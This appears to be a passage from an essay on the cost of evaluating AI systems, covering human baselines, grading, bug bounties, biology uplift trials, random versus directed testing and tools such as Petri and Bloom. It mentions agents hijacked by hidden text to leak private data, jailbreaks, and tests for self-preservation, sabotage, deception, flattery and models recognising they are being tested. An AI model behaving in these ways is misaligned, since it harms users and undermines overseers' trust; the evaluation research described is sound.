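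METR has mostly avoided this expense by estimating how long tasks take people. Its enlarged suite has 31 tasks that it puts at eight hours or more, and only five of those lengths are based on human attempts. Kwa and colleagues had earlier estimated the lengths of tasks without a successful baseline from evidence such as how long informal trial runs and similar tasks took. Estimating is much cheaper, but it makes the time horizons of the strongest models depend largely on researchers' judgement.

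The result also depends on whom the evaluator hires. Kwa and colleagues gave several issues from METR's own software to outside contractors, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The maintainer's time would have cost $12.50 even at $150 an hour, compared with $67.50 for the contractor's at $50 an hour. However, maintainers are few, and their times measure how long the work takes someone who already knows the project. The AI agents' results fitted the contractors' times better, so a time horizon probably describes the work of a capable newcomer.

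METR's usual set-up adds seconds or tens of seconds to each measurement, which is too much for timing a two-second task, so METR built a separate web app for very short tasks and had its own employees do the timing. Software can record and time people, but a human baseline still needs them. The main ways to save money are to estimate some of the times, reuse the baseline for many models, or skip the baseline. A team that only wants to find failures or rank models doesn't need to know how long a person would take.

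### Grading

Grading is cheap when a program can check the answer, and its price rises with the length of the work and the expertise needed to judge it. PaperBench has 8,316 criteria for its 20 papers, or about 416 per paper. At one minute per criterion, an expert paid $50 an hour would take about seven hours to grade a paper and cost about $350. The model OpenAI chose as grader costs $66 per paper, although people then have to check its judgements.

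Automatic grading can also make a system look better than it is. In follow-up work, METR found that agents' performance dropped substantially when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring. When Kwa and colleagues tested agents on METR's own software, the maintainers graded the results as they would a colleague's work, on a four-step scale from wrong and needing a fundamental rewrite to ready to use unchanged. Evaluators can reduce the cost of expert grading by having experts grade only a sample and using those grades to correct the automatic scores.

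### Expert probing, by the hour or by the finding

In expert probing, often called red-teaming, specialists search for ways to make a system fail instead of following a fixed list of tests. Software can repeat known attacks cheaply, so the experts' time is best spent on new ones. The price depends on how rare the expertise is, how long the search takes and who bears the risk that the experts find nothing.

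With hourly pay, the buyer bears the risk that the expert finds no failures. At $50 an hour, a 40-hour search costs $2,000 regardless of the result. But the buyer can ask for a record of what the expert tried and direct the search towards the failures that would matter most.

A bug bounty pays per finding, so the tester bears the risk of finding nothing. In March, OpenAI (2026) launched a public bounty for safety problems in its products. One category covers attacks in which hidden text hijacks a user's AI agent, for example to leak private information. Suppose a tester expects a 40-hour search for such an attack to succeed one time in five. To earn an average of $50 an hour, the tester needs $10,000 per finding. A buyer who offers less will mostly attract testers who expect to find something faster, and those testers will look where failures are easy to find.

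METR saw a similar effect with its baselines. Kwa and colleagues report that the payment scheme encouraged contractors to guess quickly or give up early so they could move on to tasks where they expected to earn more. Contractors therefore failed hard tasks more often, which distorted METR's measurements of how long tasks take.

The rules of a bounty also determine which failures people look for. OpenAI requires a hijacking attack to work at least 50% of the time. This keeps its staff from spending time on flukes, but it excludes an attack that works one time in ten, which could still succeed against 100 out of 1,000 users. The public programme also excludes jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules), though OpenAI runs private bounties for some of the more dangerous kinds, such as those involving biological risks.

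Bounties are good value for a buyer who wants many different people to search a released product and who can verify each finding quickly. They are a poor way to show that a failure is rare, because unsuccessful testers have no reason to report what they tried. The buyer also has to pay people to sort the reports, including the ones that earn no reward.

### Investigating failures

A model may fail a test because it lacks an ability, because the scaffold broke or because the task was faulty. Someone has to read the transcript to find out which, and the cost depends mostly on how long the transcripts are and how many need reading. At $50 an hour, reading 1,000 transcripts costs $25,000 if each takes half an hour.

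Reading a sample of failed runs can be enough to show the main causes of failure. Kwa and colleagues read 63, which would cost about $1,600 on the same assumptions. An early version of GPT-4 failed most often by repeating actions that didn't work, in 12 of 31 runs. OpenAI's later o1 did this in only 2 of 32 runs but gave up too early in 16, a change that the scores alone would not have shown. Software can flag suspicious transcripts for people to read, but reading a random sample of the others still helps show what it missed.

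### Trials with people

Human work is most expensive when an evaluation tests what people can do with an AI system. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work that could be misused. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to have access to leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to have only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants used harmless materials to work on tasks that model the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

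The trial offered 39 four-hour sessions, and participants attended 37 on average, for a total of about 22,600 hours, nine times the hours in METR's baselines. At an assumed $20 an hour, the participants' time alone would cost about $450,000. The laboratory, materials, staff, independent statistician and three-person committee that judged who had taken part fully would be extra. Automation could not shorten the eight weeks, although machines measured most of the laboratory results.

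AI made no significant difference to the main result. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group did better at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, a difference just short of statistical significance. A later analysis of all the tasks combined estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times.

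Only nine people completed the core tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues chose its size assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would succeed. At the success rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They suggest larger pilots or longer trials, either of which would cost more. The results came out in February 2026, six months after the trial ended, and by then developers had already replaced the models it tested.

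Even so, because the trial had a control group, it could measure how much AI helps someone who already has search engines and videos, which a model's score on a biology test cannot show. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching. The trial also captured the effect of errors that beginners can't recognize. Models often suggested incorrect genetic sequences and materials, and although the AI group requested materials sooner, it was no better at requesting the right ones.

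Trials of ordinary work can be cheaper because participants do jobs they would have done anyway. In METR's trial, open-source developers worked on their own tasks, most of them short. According to Rein, the developers were about 20% slower with AI on average and misjudged how much it helped. A larger follow-up with 57 developers was less reliable because they chose which tasks to submit and did not always report their time accurately.

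### Are experts scarcer than computing?

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that the main limit on evaluating the best models is a shortage of people who can write hard enough tests. They express a question's power to distinguish between strong models as

**d = φ(θ − c)(1 − z)**

Here θ is the difficulty of the question, c is the ability of the best models, and z, from 0 to 1, is the extent to which the question has leaked into training data or developers have tuned their models to it. The function φ is highest when θ and c are equal, so a question is most useful when it is about as hard as the best models can manage. As models improve, easy questions stop being informative and someone has to write harder ones. Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of writing them rises faster and faster, because few people have deep expertise in a subject, understand how AI systems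 fail, and are skilled at designing tests. They conclude that adding ordinary annotators cannot make up for the shortage, and that public money should help pay for the work.

Esposito and Zhang's evidence comes from micro1, a company that recruits experts for AI training and evaluation. Its data cover more than 1,000 professionals, who earned on average 15% to 25% more per hour than in their main jobs. For the hardest tasks and rarest credentials, the premium was 35% to 50%. These premiums support the idea that some expertise is scarce, but they are small compared with other differences in cost. Raising pay by 50% would increase the estimate for METR's baselines from $126,000 to $190,000, while the most expensive agent run on the GAIA benchmark cost 363 times as much as the cheapest. The data also come from a company that sells expert labour, and Esposito and Zhang do not compare the price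 of that labour with the price of computing.

Hugging Face argues the opposite, that academic groups, public institutes and journalists now run out of money for computing before they reach any technical limit. It estimates that comparing six models on PaperBench, with three runs each, would cost more than $150,000. But its examples mostly involve running existing benchmarks, which experts have already written.

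Whether people or computing costs more therefore depends on how often the evaluator reuses the test. If METR's thousand or so rollouts cost $10 each, the average in AISI's hacking tests, computing would cost about $10,000 per model and would match the estimated cost of the human baselines after about 13 models. On RE-Bench, even at the highest hardware cost, computing would take 34 passes to match the experts' pay at $50 an hour, or fewer if the agents' tokens were included. People are likely to be the larger expense for a new test that only a few models will take, but computing soon costs more on an established benchmark with automatic grading.

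Time is the stronger argument for Esposito and Zhang's view. An evaluator with enough money can run a thousand rollouts at once and have the results in a day or so, but a four-week human baseline takes at least four weeks, even if a suitable person can start immediately. The shortage is not always of expertise, though. Hong and colleagues needed far more hours than METR did, and nearly all of them came from beginners.

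## Choosing between random and directed tests

Directing tests towards the situation the tester wants to examine wastes fewer tests, but someone has to write the software to do it, and each test may take longer to generate. In the cost model, directing tests raises F and g and is meant to raise a, the share of tests that are useful. Chance and colleagues' experiment in simulated driving gives enough detail to work out when directing tests is worth the extra cost.

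### A pedestrian steps into the road

Chance and colleagues simulated a straight two-lane road, 99 metres long, with a pavement on each side. A car drives along it at about 20 mph while software agents play the pedestrians. The tests check whether the car avoids hitting a pedestrian whenever it still can. The car needs 12 metres to stop, so a test is poor if a pedestrian steps out closer than that, because the car can't avoid the collision. A test is useful if a pedestrian enters the stretch of road just beyond that distance, which the car would reach between 1.33 and 2.33 seconds later.

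The team wrote four kinds of pedestrian and ran each kind 1,000 times, using the same random starting positions for all four. It tried between 1 and 20 pedestrians at a time. With three, the results were:

| Behaviour | What each pedestrian does | Lines of code | Useful tests | CPU time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | stands still or steps in any direction | 23 | 42.7% | 0.09 s |
| Constrained random | walks along the pavement and crosses at a random moment | 82 | 56.0% | 0.08 s |
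| Proximity | walks along the pavement and crosses when the car comes within range | 86 | 85.5% | 0.37 s |
| Election | as for proximity, but only the pedestrian nearest the car crosses | 235 | 71.7% | 0.49 s |

The proximity pedestrians produced twice as many useful tests as the random ones. Constrained random is a fairer comparison, though, because few testers would pay to simulate pedestrians moving at random once they had seen the results. The share of useful tests was 29.5 percentage points higher with proximity pedestrians than with constrained random ones. The proximity version needed four more lines of code, which make the pedestrian check how far away the car is before crossing.

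The election pedestrians took another 149 lines of code and did worse than the proximity pedestrians. Only one election pedestrian may cross in each test, so there is one attempt, whereas every proximity pedestrian within range makes its own. Chance and colleagues included the election behaviour because one person crossing is more realistic than several stepping out together. However, their measure of realism, which mainly penalises time spent in the road, showed no significant difference between the two.

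A tester could also keep the random behaviour and add more pedestrians. The directed behaviours' lead was largest with one pedestrian and shrank quickly as more were added, because in a crowd someone wanders into the right place by chance. With ten or more pedestrians, all four behaviours produced similar shares of useful tests. But adding pedestrians takes more computing, and it makes the tests less like real traffic because the random pedestrians spend much of their time standing in the road.

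### When the slower generator wins

The CPU times in the table cover only the pedestrians' decisions. On those alone, directing the tests is a bad bargain: a useful test takes 0.08 / 0.56 = 0.14 seconds with constrained random pedestrians and 0.37 / 0.855 = 0.43 seconds with proximity ones. But the simulator also has to work out the movements of the car and everything else on the road, and it does so for useless tests as well as useful ones. If that takes s seconds per run, and the pedestrians' decisions take t, a useful test takes (t + s) / a seconds:

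| Simulator time per run (s) | Random | Constrained random | Proximity | Election |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| 1 second | 2.6 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| 10 seconds | 23.6 | 18.0 | 12.1 | 14.6 |

Proximity and constrained random break even when

**(0.37 + s) / 0.855 = (0.08 + s) / 0.56**

which gives s ≈ 0.47 seconds. Against the fully random pedestrians, the break-even point is about 0.19 seconds. A simulator that models cameras and other traffic in detail probably takes far longer than either, so for most serious driving tests the slower generator would win.

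The CPU time that Chance and colleagues report could also be in seconds per useful test rather than per run. If so, the break-even point against random pedestrians rises to 0.24 seconds, while the break-even point against constrained random stays at 0.47 seconds.

Directed tests also finish sooner, since a run ends as soon as a pedestrian enters the target stretch. Useful tests lasted 6.8 simulated seconds on average with proximity pedestrians and 8.8 with constrained random ones. If a failed test lasts until the car reaches the end of the road, after 11 seconds, these averages rise to 7.4 and 9.8 seconds across all runs. Directing the tests is then worthwhile if the simulator takes at least about a third of a second to complete an average constrained random run.

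All these figures come from one requirement on a toy road. The car drives straight at a constant speed, so the experiment measures how often a test reaches the right situation, not how often the car fails. A car that slowed down for people near the kerb might disrupt the pedestrians' timing. The proximity pedestrians also set off when the car is at roughly the same distance each time, so their tests may resemble one another, and the 85.5% may overstate how useful they are. Lines of code are also only a rough guide to development cost, because a four-line rule can take days to find.

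### The break-even rule

The same comparison works in money and can include the cost of building the generator. Let c be the full cost of one test (g + r + v in the cost model), and let the subscripts d and r stand for directed and random. Getting k useful tests costs F + k × c/a with either method. Setting the two totals equal gives the number of useful tests after which the directed generator has repaid its extra fixed cost:

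**k = (F_d − F_r) / (c_r/a_r − c_d/a_d)**

Suppose a directed generator costs $2,000 more to build than a random one, and each test costs $5.50 with the directed generator and $5 with the random one. Suppose also that, as in the driving experiment, 85.5% of directed tests and 56% of random tests are useful. A useful test then costs $6.43 with the directed generator and $8.93 with the random one, a saving of $2.50. The directed generator recovers its extra building cost after about 800 useful tests, or roughly 940 runs. A tester who needs only 200 useful tests would spend less with the random generator, while one who needs 5,000 would save about $10,500 with the directed one.

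If a useful test costs the same with both methods, the denominator is zero and the tester never recovers the extra $2,000. If it costs more with the directed generator, the denominator is negative, and the tester loses $2,000 at the start and a little more with every test. This is true of the election pedestrians compared with the proximity ones, however slow the simulator is, because they need more code and CPU time and miss more often.

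The denominator is positive only if

**c_d / c_r < a_d / a_r**

Directing the tests is worthwhile only if it raises the share of useful tests by a larger factor than it raises the cost of a test. The proximity pedestrians raised that share from 56% to 85.5%, a factor of 1.53, so a directed test can cost up to 53% more than a random one. Since c includes running and checking, 53% is a large allowance when tests are expensive. For an AI agent whose rollouts cost $10 each and take half an hour to read at $50 an hour, a random test costs about $35. A generator with the same advantage could spend about $18 more on each test before random testing became cheaper per useful test. For a program that runs in a thousandth of a second and checks its own answers, even a brief calculation before each test can outweigh the gain.

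A tester can sometimes raise the yield of random tests by filtering them before running them, without needing a directed generator. Each useful test then costs g/a + r + v, because the tester pays to run and check only the tests that pass the filter. If generating and filtering a candidate costs 10 cents and one in 20 is useful, the tester spends $2 to find a useful test and $35 to run and check it. Running all 20 would cost about $700. The saving depends on whether the filter can recognise a useful test in advance, which is easy for a car that never changes speed and much harder for a system that reacts.

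The share of useful tests is usually unknown at the start, but a short pilot can show whether it differs greatly between generators. With 50 trial runs of each generator, the margin of error would be about 14 points on a share of 56% and 10 points on one of 85.5%, which is small enough to tell the two apart. A pilot helps less when useful tests are very rare, because 50 runs may contain none.

The rule assumes that k useful tests are needed and doesn't account for their value. Microsoft's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* does account for the value of fuzzing, which means running a program on many random or randomly altered inputs to make it crash. It compares the costs of fuzzing (one-time infrastructure, each iteration and the handling of each bug) with the cost of not fuzzing, which is mostly the cost of patching vulnerabilities that fuzzing could have prevented.

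### Testing one of each kind

Testers can direct tests in advance, without reacting to the system's behavior. In partition testing, the tester sorts the possible inputs into classes and tries at least one from each. Someone testing a chatbot on tax might sort questions by country and type of income. Researchers since the 1980s have found that partition testing is often only slightly better than random testing, even though random testing can pick one class five times and miss another altogether.

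Let θ be the share of all inputs on which the system fails. The chance that n random tests find at least one failure is

**1 − (1 − θ)ⁿ**

With one test from each of m classes, whose failure rates are θ₁ to θₘ, the chance is

**1 − (1 − θ₁)(1 − θ₂) … (1 − θₘ)**

Suppose there are 25 equally common classes of input, and the system fails on every input in one class and on none in the others. Partition testing with one input per class always finds the failure. 25 random tests find it with probability 1 − 0.96²⁵, or 64%, and 74 give a 95% chance. Random testing does this well even though the example is the most favorable one for partition testing when classes are equally common.

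Real classes of inputs are less uniform. *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* (Hamlet and Taylor, 1990) describes a 1984 simulation by Duran and Ntafos in which classes varied in how often random tests hit them. Each class had a 2% chance of failing on nearly every input, and otherwise failed less than 4.9% of the time. On average, 32 random tests did as well as one test from each of 25 classes. In this model, a partition test is therefore worth buying only if it costs less than 1.28 times as much as a random one, including the cost of devising the classes.

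Hamlet and Taylor suspected that the result depended on the particular numbers, so they varied the failure rates, the number of classes and the number of tests per class. They report that random testing was always at least 80% as effective as partition testing, but the gap could be wider. In one of their settings, the average chance of finding a failure was 34% with random tests and 49% with partition tests. Dividing those averages gives about 0.7, yet they list the ratio as 0.85. They probably averaged the ratio over individual trials, including many in which neither method had much to find.

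Partition testing did better when Hamlet and Taylor put the failures in classes that random tests seldom reach. Making the classes purer, so that nearly all the inputs in each would pass or nearly all would fail, mattered much less. They concluded that partition testing gains its advantage only from testing more heavily where failures are likely. The same explanation fits the proximity pedestrians, whose four extra lines of code add only the knowledge that the dangerous moment comes when the car is close.

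Partition testing can do worse than random testing if the classes are based on wrong knowledge. *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing* (Böhme and Paul, 2015) summarises Weyuker and Jeng's (1991) finding that the value of partition testing varies with the failure rate of each class. For example, if nine of 100 possible inputs make the system fail, two random tests have a 17% chance of finding a failure. If the tester instead splits the inputs into a class of 90 and a class of 10 and runs one test from each, the chance is 90% when all nine failing inputs are in the small class, but only 10% when they are all in the large one, because half the tests go to a tenth of the inputs.

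Splitting the tests in proportion to the size of the classes removes this risk. Ten random tests have a 61.1% chance of finding a failure. With nine tests in the large class and one in the small class, the chance is 61.3% if the failures are in the large class and at least 90% if they are in the small one. Proportional splitting is a safeguard when the tester has no idea where the failures are, and it needs no extra tests. A tester who has a good idea of where they are should concentrate the tests there instead, but the results will then no longer show how often the system fails in ordinary use.

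These comparisons are mostly simulations, with failure rates that Hamlet and Taylor considered too high for released software. They also measure the chance of finding any failure, so a trivial fault counts as much as a disaster. Hamlet and Taylor still regarded partition testing as essential in software development, and as the only way to look for catastrophic failures that are too rare to turn up in ordinary use. The tester can start from such a failure and work backwards to the inputs that might cause it.

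### How slow can a systematic method be?

Böhme and Paul asked how much longer a systematic test can take before random testing overtakes it. They assumed that inputs fall into classes in which either every input fails or none does. Their idealized systematic method knows these classes and tests each exactly once, in random order. Random testing draws inputs without knowing the classes, so it often hits one it has already tested. The goal is to cover a share x of the input space, meaning that x of all inputs belong to a class that has been tested at least once.

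The calculation is simplest if all m classes are the same size. The systematic method needs xm tests. If each takes L times as long as a random test, the total is xmL units of time. After n random tests, the expected share covered is 1 − (1 − 1/m)ⁿ, which for a large number of classes is close to 1 − e^(−n/m), where e ≈ 2.718. Random testing therefore needs about −m × ln(1 − x) units of time to cover x. Setting the two equal gives

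**L = −ln(1 − x) / x**

To cover 90% of the inputs before random testing does, a systematic method must take less than about 2.6 times as long per test (L = 2.303 / 0.9 ≈ 2.6). If a random test takes 10 milliseconds, a systematic test must take less than about 26 milliseconds. For 99% coverage, the limit rises to 4.65 times as long as a random test.

Random testing can cover more inputs than systematic testing at first and fewer later. With 100 equal classes of input and systematic tests that each take twice as long as a random one, random testing covers 55% of the inputs after 80 units of time, while systematic testing covers 40%. Both reach 80% at 160 units. After that, systematic testing covers more, because most random tests repeat classes already tried.

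Classes are rarely the same size, so Böhme and Paul also derived a limit that holds approximately for classes of any size, provided x is at least 63%:

**L ≤ 1 / (e × x × (1 − x))**

For 90% coverage, the formula gives 1 / (2.718 × 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 4.1. If random tests take 10 milliseconds each, a systematic method that takes more than 41 milliseconds per test will on average lose to them. Because this is an upper limit, a method that takes 35 milliseconds may also lose. At 99% coverage the limit rises to 37, but the true break-even point in Böhme and Paul's simulations was never above 7. The simpler formula for equal classes, which gives 4.65, would have been a better guide there.

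The systematic method can take even longer per test and still match random testing when the aim is to find rare errors rather than to cover most of the inputs. In one simulation, most of the 1,000 classes each held less than a millionth of the input space, and the errors were usually in the small classes. After 10,000 tests, random testing had found fewer than 3 of the 20 errors on average. A systematic method could have taken 100 times as long per test and still found as many in the same time.

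Both results probably make the systematic method look better than it is, since real testers don't know the classes in advance. They would test some classes twice and miss others, and the remaining classes would often become harder to reach as testing went on. The model also assumes that an input that fails once always fails. AI models can answer the same prompt differently each time, so one test can't show whether a whole class fails, and a systematic tester would have to use part of the test budget on repeats.

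L compares the full cost of the tests, including running and checking. Suppose running and checking an agent's rollout costs $35 with either method, generating a random test costs nothing, and the aim is to cover 90% of equal classes. Systematic testing would then keep its advantage as long as generating each test cost less than about $55. In software testing, a run may take milliseconds, so the same calculation can leave too little time for any serious analysis when generating a test.

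### Spreading the tests out

Adaptive random testing is meant to give some of the benefits of partitions without requiring the tester to devise them. It rests on the assumption that failure-causing inputs lie close together, so if one input passes, the next test should be far from it. Before each test, the software generates several random candidates and picks the one furthest from all earlier tests. This often finds the first failure in fewer tests than purely random testing.

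Most of the computation in adaptive random testing goes into measuring distances between tests. Biagiola, Feldt and Tonella (2024) explain in *Adaptive Random Testing with Q-grams* that the number of distance calculations rises with the square of the number of tests. With ten candidates per test, 1,000 tests take about 5 million calculations and 100,000 tests take about 50 billion.

In *Adaptive random testing*, Arcuri and Briand (2011) tried the method on 3,727 altered versions of programs, using nearly ten trillion test cases. Once they counted the time spent calculating distances between test cases, the method was highly inefficient even on trivial problems. On a well-known exercise, a program that classifies triangles by their side lengths, random testing found failures within a few milliseconds, while the adaptive method took prohibitively long. When they used small test sets of a fixed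 size and did not count the time spent on distances, the adaptive method did only slightly better than random testing.

Bertrand Meyer, whose group had extended the method to object-oriented programs, accepted part of the criticism. In the group's own experiments, the adaptive method usually needed significantly fewer tests to find a fault but took 1.6 times as long on average. In *Testing insights*, Meyer (2011) agreed that the number of tests before the first failure is not a very useful measure and that testers should count the faults found over time. But he rejected the evidence from altered programs. He argued that software that inserts faults automatically tends to produce slips, such as a plus sign changed to a minus, while the faults that matter come from a programmer's mistaken reasoning. He knew of no good studies that settled whether inserted faults resemble real ones. His objection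 casts more doubt on the size of Arcuri and Briand's effect than on its direction, because his own group's results on real software also showed the adaptive method to be slower.

The argument about time is weaker for AI agents. Five million simple distance calculations cost far less than a single $10 rollout, so an evaluator planning 1,000 rollouts could choose widely spaced tests for almost no extra money. It is less clear that those tests would be any better. Arcuri and Briand found only a small gain at a fixed number of tests, which is discouraging. Distance is also harder to define for written tasks than for the sides of a triangle, because two prompts can differ in nearly every word and still expose the same weakness.

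### Why each new failure costs more

Random testing finds common failures first. Once the developer has fixed those, the same amount of testing finds fewer failures. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured how quickly the number falls, using more than four years of processor time on nearly 300 open-source programs. By then Google was running fuzzers on more than 25,000 machines and had found about 16,000 bugs in its Chrome browser and 11,000 in other open-source projects.

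Böhme and Falk found that adding machines greatly speeds up finding known vulnerabilities but does little to uncover unknown ones. Doubling the number of machines halves the time needed to find the same vulnerabilities. By their calculation, 512 machines could find in under a minute what took one machine 5 hours and 40 minutes. But finding more vulnerabilities in the same time requires multiplying the number of machines for each additional vulnerability. In their hypothetical example, Google finds nothing new in a month on 25,000 machines, then finds five critical bugs with 100 times as many. At that rate, each new bug takes about 2.5 times as many machines as the one before, so ten bugs would take 10,000 times the original number.

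The cost rises this way because some bugs are much rarer than others. If a bug shows up in one test out of every 1,000, finding it takes about 1,000 tests. If each further bug is half as common as the last, the second takes about 2,000 tests and the third 4,000. When the first bug costs $1 to find, the tenth costs about $512 and the twentieth more than $500,000. Böhme and Falk simulated this pattern and, with enough bugs, found the same steady rise in cost as in the real programs. The law does not hold if all the remaining bugs are equally rare or only one is left. In those cases, doubling the number of tests nearly doubles the chance of finding a bug at first.

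The estimates for new bugs are optimistic because they assume that any machine's discovery reached all the others at once. They were rescaled from the results of ordinary runs, not measured by running thousands of machines together. In a smaller experiment, 32 fuzzers that did not share their discoveries did little better than 32 that made no use of earlier test results. The pattern was also less regular on some programs. On the network tool Wireshark, 64 machines covered no more code than 8 by one measure, while on the library libxml2, coverage rose suddenly during a much longer run.

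Programs and AI models fail in different ways, so the exact rate may not carry over. AISI's hacking tests show a similar pattern, though, with each doubling of the token budget adding about the same number of points. In both cases, spending twice as much will probably not turn up twice as many new things.

Practitioners who discussed the results with Böhme and Falk recommended improving the fuzzer over buying more machines. One pointed out that a bug's rarity depends on how the tester generates the inputs. A fuzzer that uses the grammar of a file format wastes fewer tests on files that the program rejects at once, so it reaches deeper code at a fraction of the cost. Similarly, directed testing of an AI system can make a failure that appears once in 10,000 random conversations appear once in 50. Even if a directed test costs ten times as much as a random one, finding that failure would cost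 a twentieth as much.

Random testing finds new classes of input quickly at first and more slowly later, so Böhme and Paul recommend starting with it and then switching to systematic testing. Their hybrid method records how long random testing takes to find each new class and uses those times to predict how long the next will take. It switches when the expected wait is longer than one systematic test. If a systematic test takes five times as long as a random one and the classes are equal in size, the switch comes when random testing has covered 80% of them. In 24,000 simulation runs across all three methods, the hybrid did about as well as the better of the other two, or beat both.

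Testers who have no list of classes can apply the same idea to distinct failures. *STADS* (2018) treats testing as a search for new species, which lets testers use the discoveries so far to estimate how many more to expect. They can then compare the cost of finding the next new failure with random tests to the cost of finding one with a directed search. Suppose random tests cost $5 each and an expert search costs $10,000 per finding, as in the earlier bug bounty example. On price alone, testers should stay with random tests until they expect to need more than 2,000 of them to find something new. They should switch sooner if random tests would almost never find the failures they fear most.

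## Using language models to write and run the tests

An expert search is expensive because a person has to invent each situation, hold the conversation and read the result. A language model can now do most of this work. This is a form of directed testing because the model reacts to what the tested system does, so the same break-even rule applies.

### How a model acts as tester

Anthropic released Petri, a free tool that uses AI models to test other AI models, in October 2025. A test has four steps:

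1. A researcher writes a seed instruction, a few sentences describing a situation and a behaviour to look for. For example, the seed might ask whether a model working through a company's files will report evidence of wrongdoing to outsiders.
2. A tester model acts out the situation. It writes the tested model's instructions, plays the user and makes up the tools and their results, so if the tested model sends an email, the tester invents the reply. It can also rewind the conversation and try something else.
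3. A grader model reads the transcript and scores it for qualities such as deception and flattery. The current version has 38 of them, according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, each scored from 1 to 10 with a written justification that cites specific messages.
4. People read the transcripts with the worst scores, decide which failures are real and rewrite the seeds that did not work.

In a hand-built evaluation, researchers build the tools and documents, run the models, read the transcripts and compile the results themselves. Anthropic says Petri cuts the hands-on work of trying out an idea to minutes. The first trial used 111 seeds on 14 models. In January, Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) raised the number of seeds to 181. Two tester models each ran every seed, producing 362 transcripts per tested model, and three graders scored each transcript.

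Petri looks for failures across many behaviours, while Bloom, which Anthropic released in December 2025, measures how often one chosen behaviour occurs. One model interprets the researcher's description of the behaviour and invents scenarios, a tester acts them out, and a grader scores the results. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, used it to test 16 models for four behaviours, including self-preservation and sabotage on instruction. They ran three suites of 100 rollouts for each combination of model and behaviour, or 19,200 in total. Devising, refining and generating the tests took only a few days. A rollout counts as showing the behaviour if it scores at least 7 out of 10. The resulting percentage comes from scenarios designed to bring the behaviour out, so it is not a failure rate for ordinary use.

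Anthropic has since handed Petri to Meridian Labs, an evaluation nonprofit, so that the industry will see its results as neutral. The third version of Petri includes Bloom. Users of Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* can start from one of about 20 ready-made behaviours and ask for variations on each scenario, such as the same request made under time pressure. Five scenarios with two variations each make 15 tests, counting the originals.

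### Which costs fall and which rise

The largest savings come from having models do the first reading of transcripts. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) estimates that three people would need about 35 hours in total to rate 100 five-minute sessions with a voice assistant, which would cost $1,750 at $50 an hour. Two models could do it for a few dollars. In the same estimate, however, people still rate two contentious qualities out of eight and spot-check 10% of the rest. If every quality takes equally long to rate, about 11 hours of human work remain, and the saving is roughly two-thirds.

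Models can also check test tasks for faults. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) puts the cost at about $0.60 per task, or $200 to $400 for a benchmark of 500 tasks.

Writing tests also gets cheaper, but it still takes skilled work. Anthropic says in its advice on seeds that it spends most of its time thinking up behaviours and situations. Researchers then try the drafts on a few models, read the transcripts and revise any seeds that misled the tester.

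The main new expense is the tester. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* that an ordinary Petri test of up to 30 turns cost between $0.83 and $1.53, depending on the model tested and not counting the grader. At those prices, 362 transcripts would cost about $300 to $550 before grading. In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) measured an average of 717,000 tokens per Petri run, of which the tester used 65% and the tested model about 15%. Their own tool, SimpleAudit, which has a simpler tester that only sends messages as a user, averaged 422,000 tokens.

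Comparing models also takes repeated runs. On SimpleAudit's 100-point scale, the score from a single run of a safety-trained model was typically 8.3 points away from the average of ten runs. With nine runs the gap shrank to 0.9 points, but this understates the uncertainty because the nine runs were part of the ten. Run-to-run variation is a better guide, and its standard deviation was 4.4 and 5.0 points for two of the Norwegian-language models that Gautam and colleagues tested. Averaging ten runs reduces the uncertainty to about 1.5 points, which is enough to distinguish models six points apart but not models two points apart.

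A stronger tester can make models harder to compare. When Gautam and colleagues used GPT-5 as the tester, the safety-trained models all scored poorly and the differences between them nearly disappeared. Those results would be useful to someone looking for failures, but of little use to a customer choosing between models. Gupta and colleagues found a different problem with GPT-5 when they tested a model they had instructed to become more and more peppy during a conversation. With other testers, it scored about 6 points higher for this habit than the ordinary model, but with GPT-5 it scored only about 1 point higher.

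### How reliable the grader is

Gupta and colleagues scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 models. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest, with a rank correlation of 0.86 (1 would mean it ranked the transcripts in exactly the same order as the people did), followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. Agreement was best for very low and very high scores, which matter most for deciding whether a behaviour occurred. But the team had refined the grader's instructions by studying these two models' mistakes, so other models may have been at a disadvantage.

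They also tested the whole process on ten models with planted quirks, such as flattering the user. Bloom distinguished nine of them from the ordinary versions. The tenth model's quirk was self-promotion, and reading the transcripts showed that the ordinary model promoted itself just as much.

Newer models are better graders, and they do better when they score one quality at a time. Ahlqvist and colleagues had a person rate 65 transcripts for signs that the tested model knew it was in a test. Claude Opus 5's scores had a correlation of 0.82 with the person's ratings when it scored only that quality, and 0.76 when it scored all of Petri's qualities at once. GPT-5.4's correlations were 0.25 and 0.16, which made it useless for this purpose. The team chose to average the scores of Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which still differed from the person's ratings by about 1.5 points on the ten-point scale.

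This comparison probably overstates how well the graders did. The sample included only transcripts that at least one grader had flagged, so it left out any that they all missed. The person also read the graders' justifications before rating each transcript, which could have pulled the human scores towards the graders' scores.

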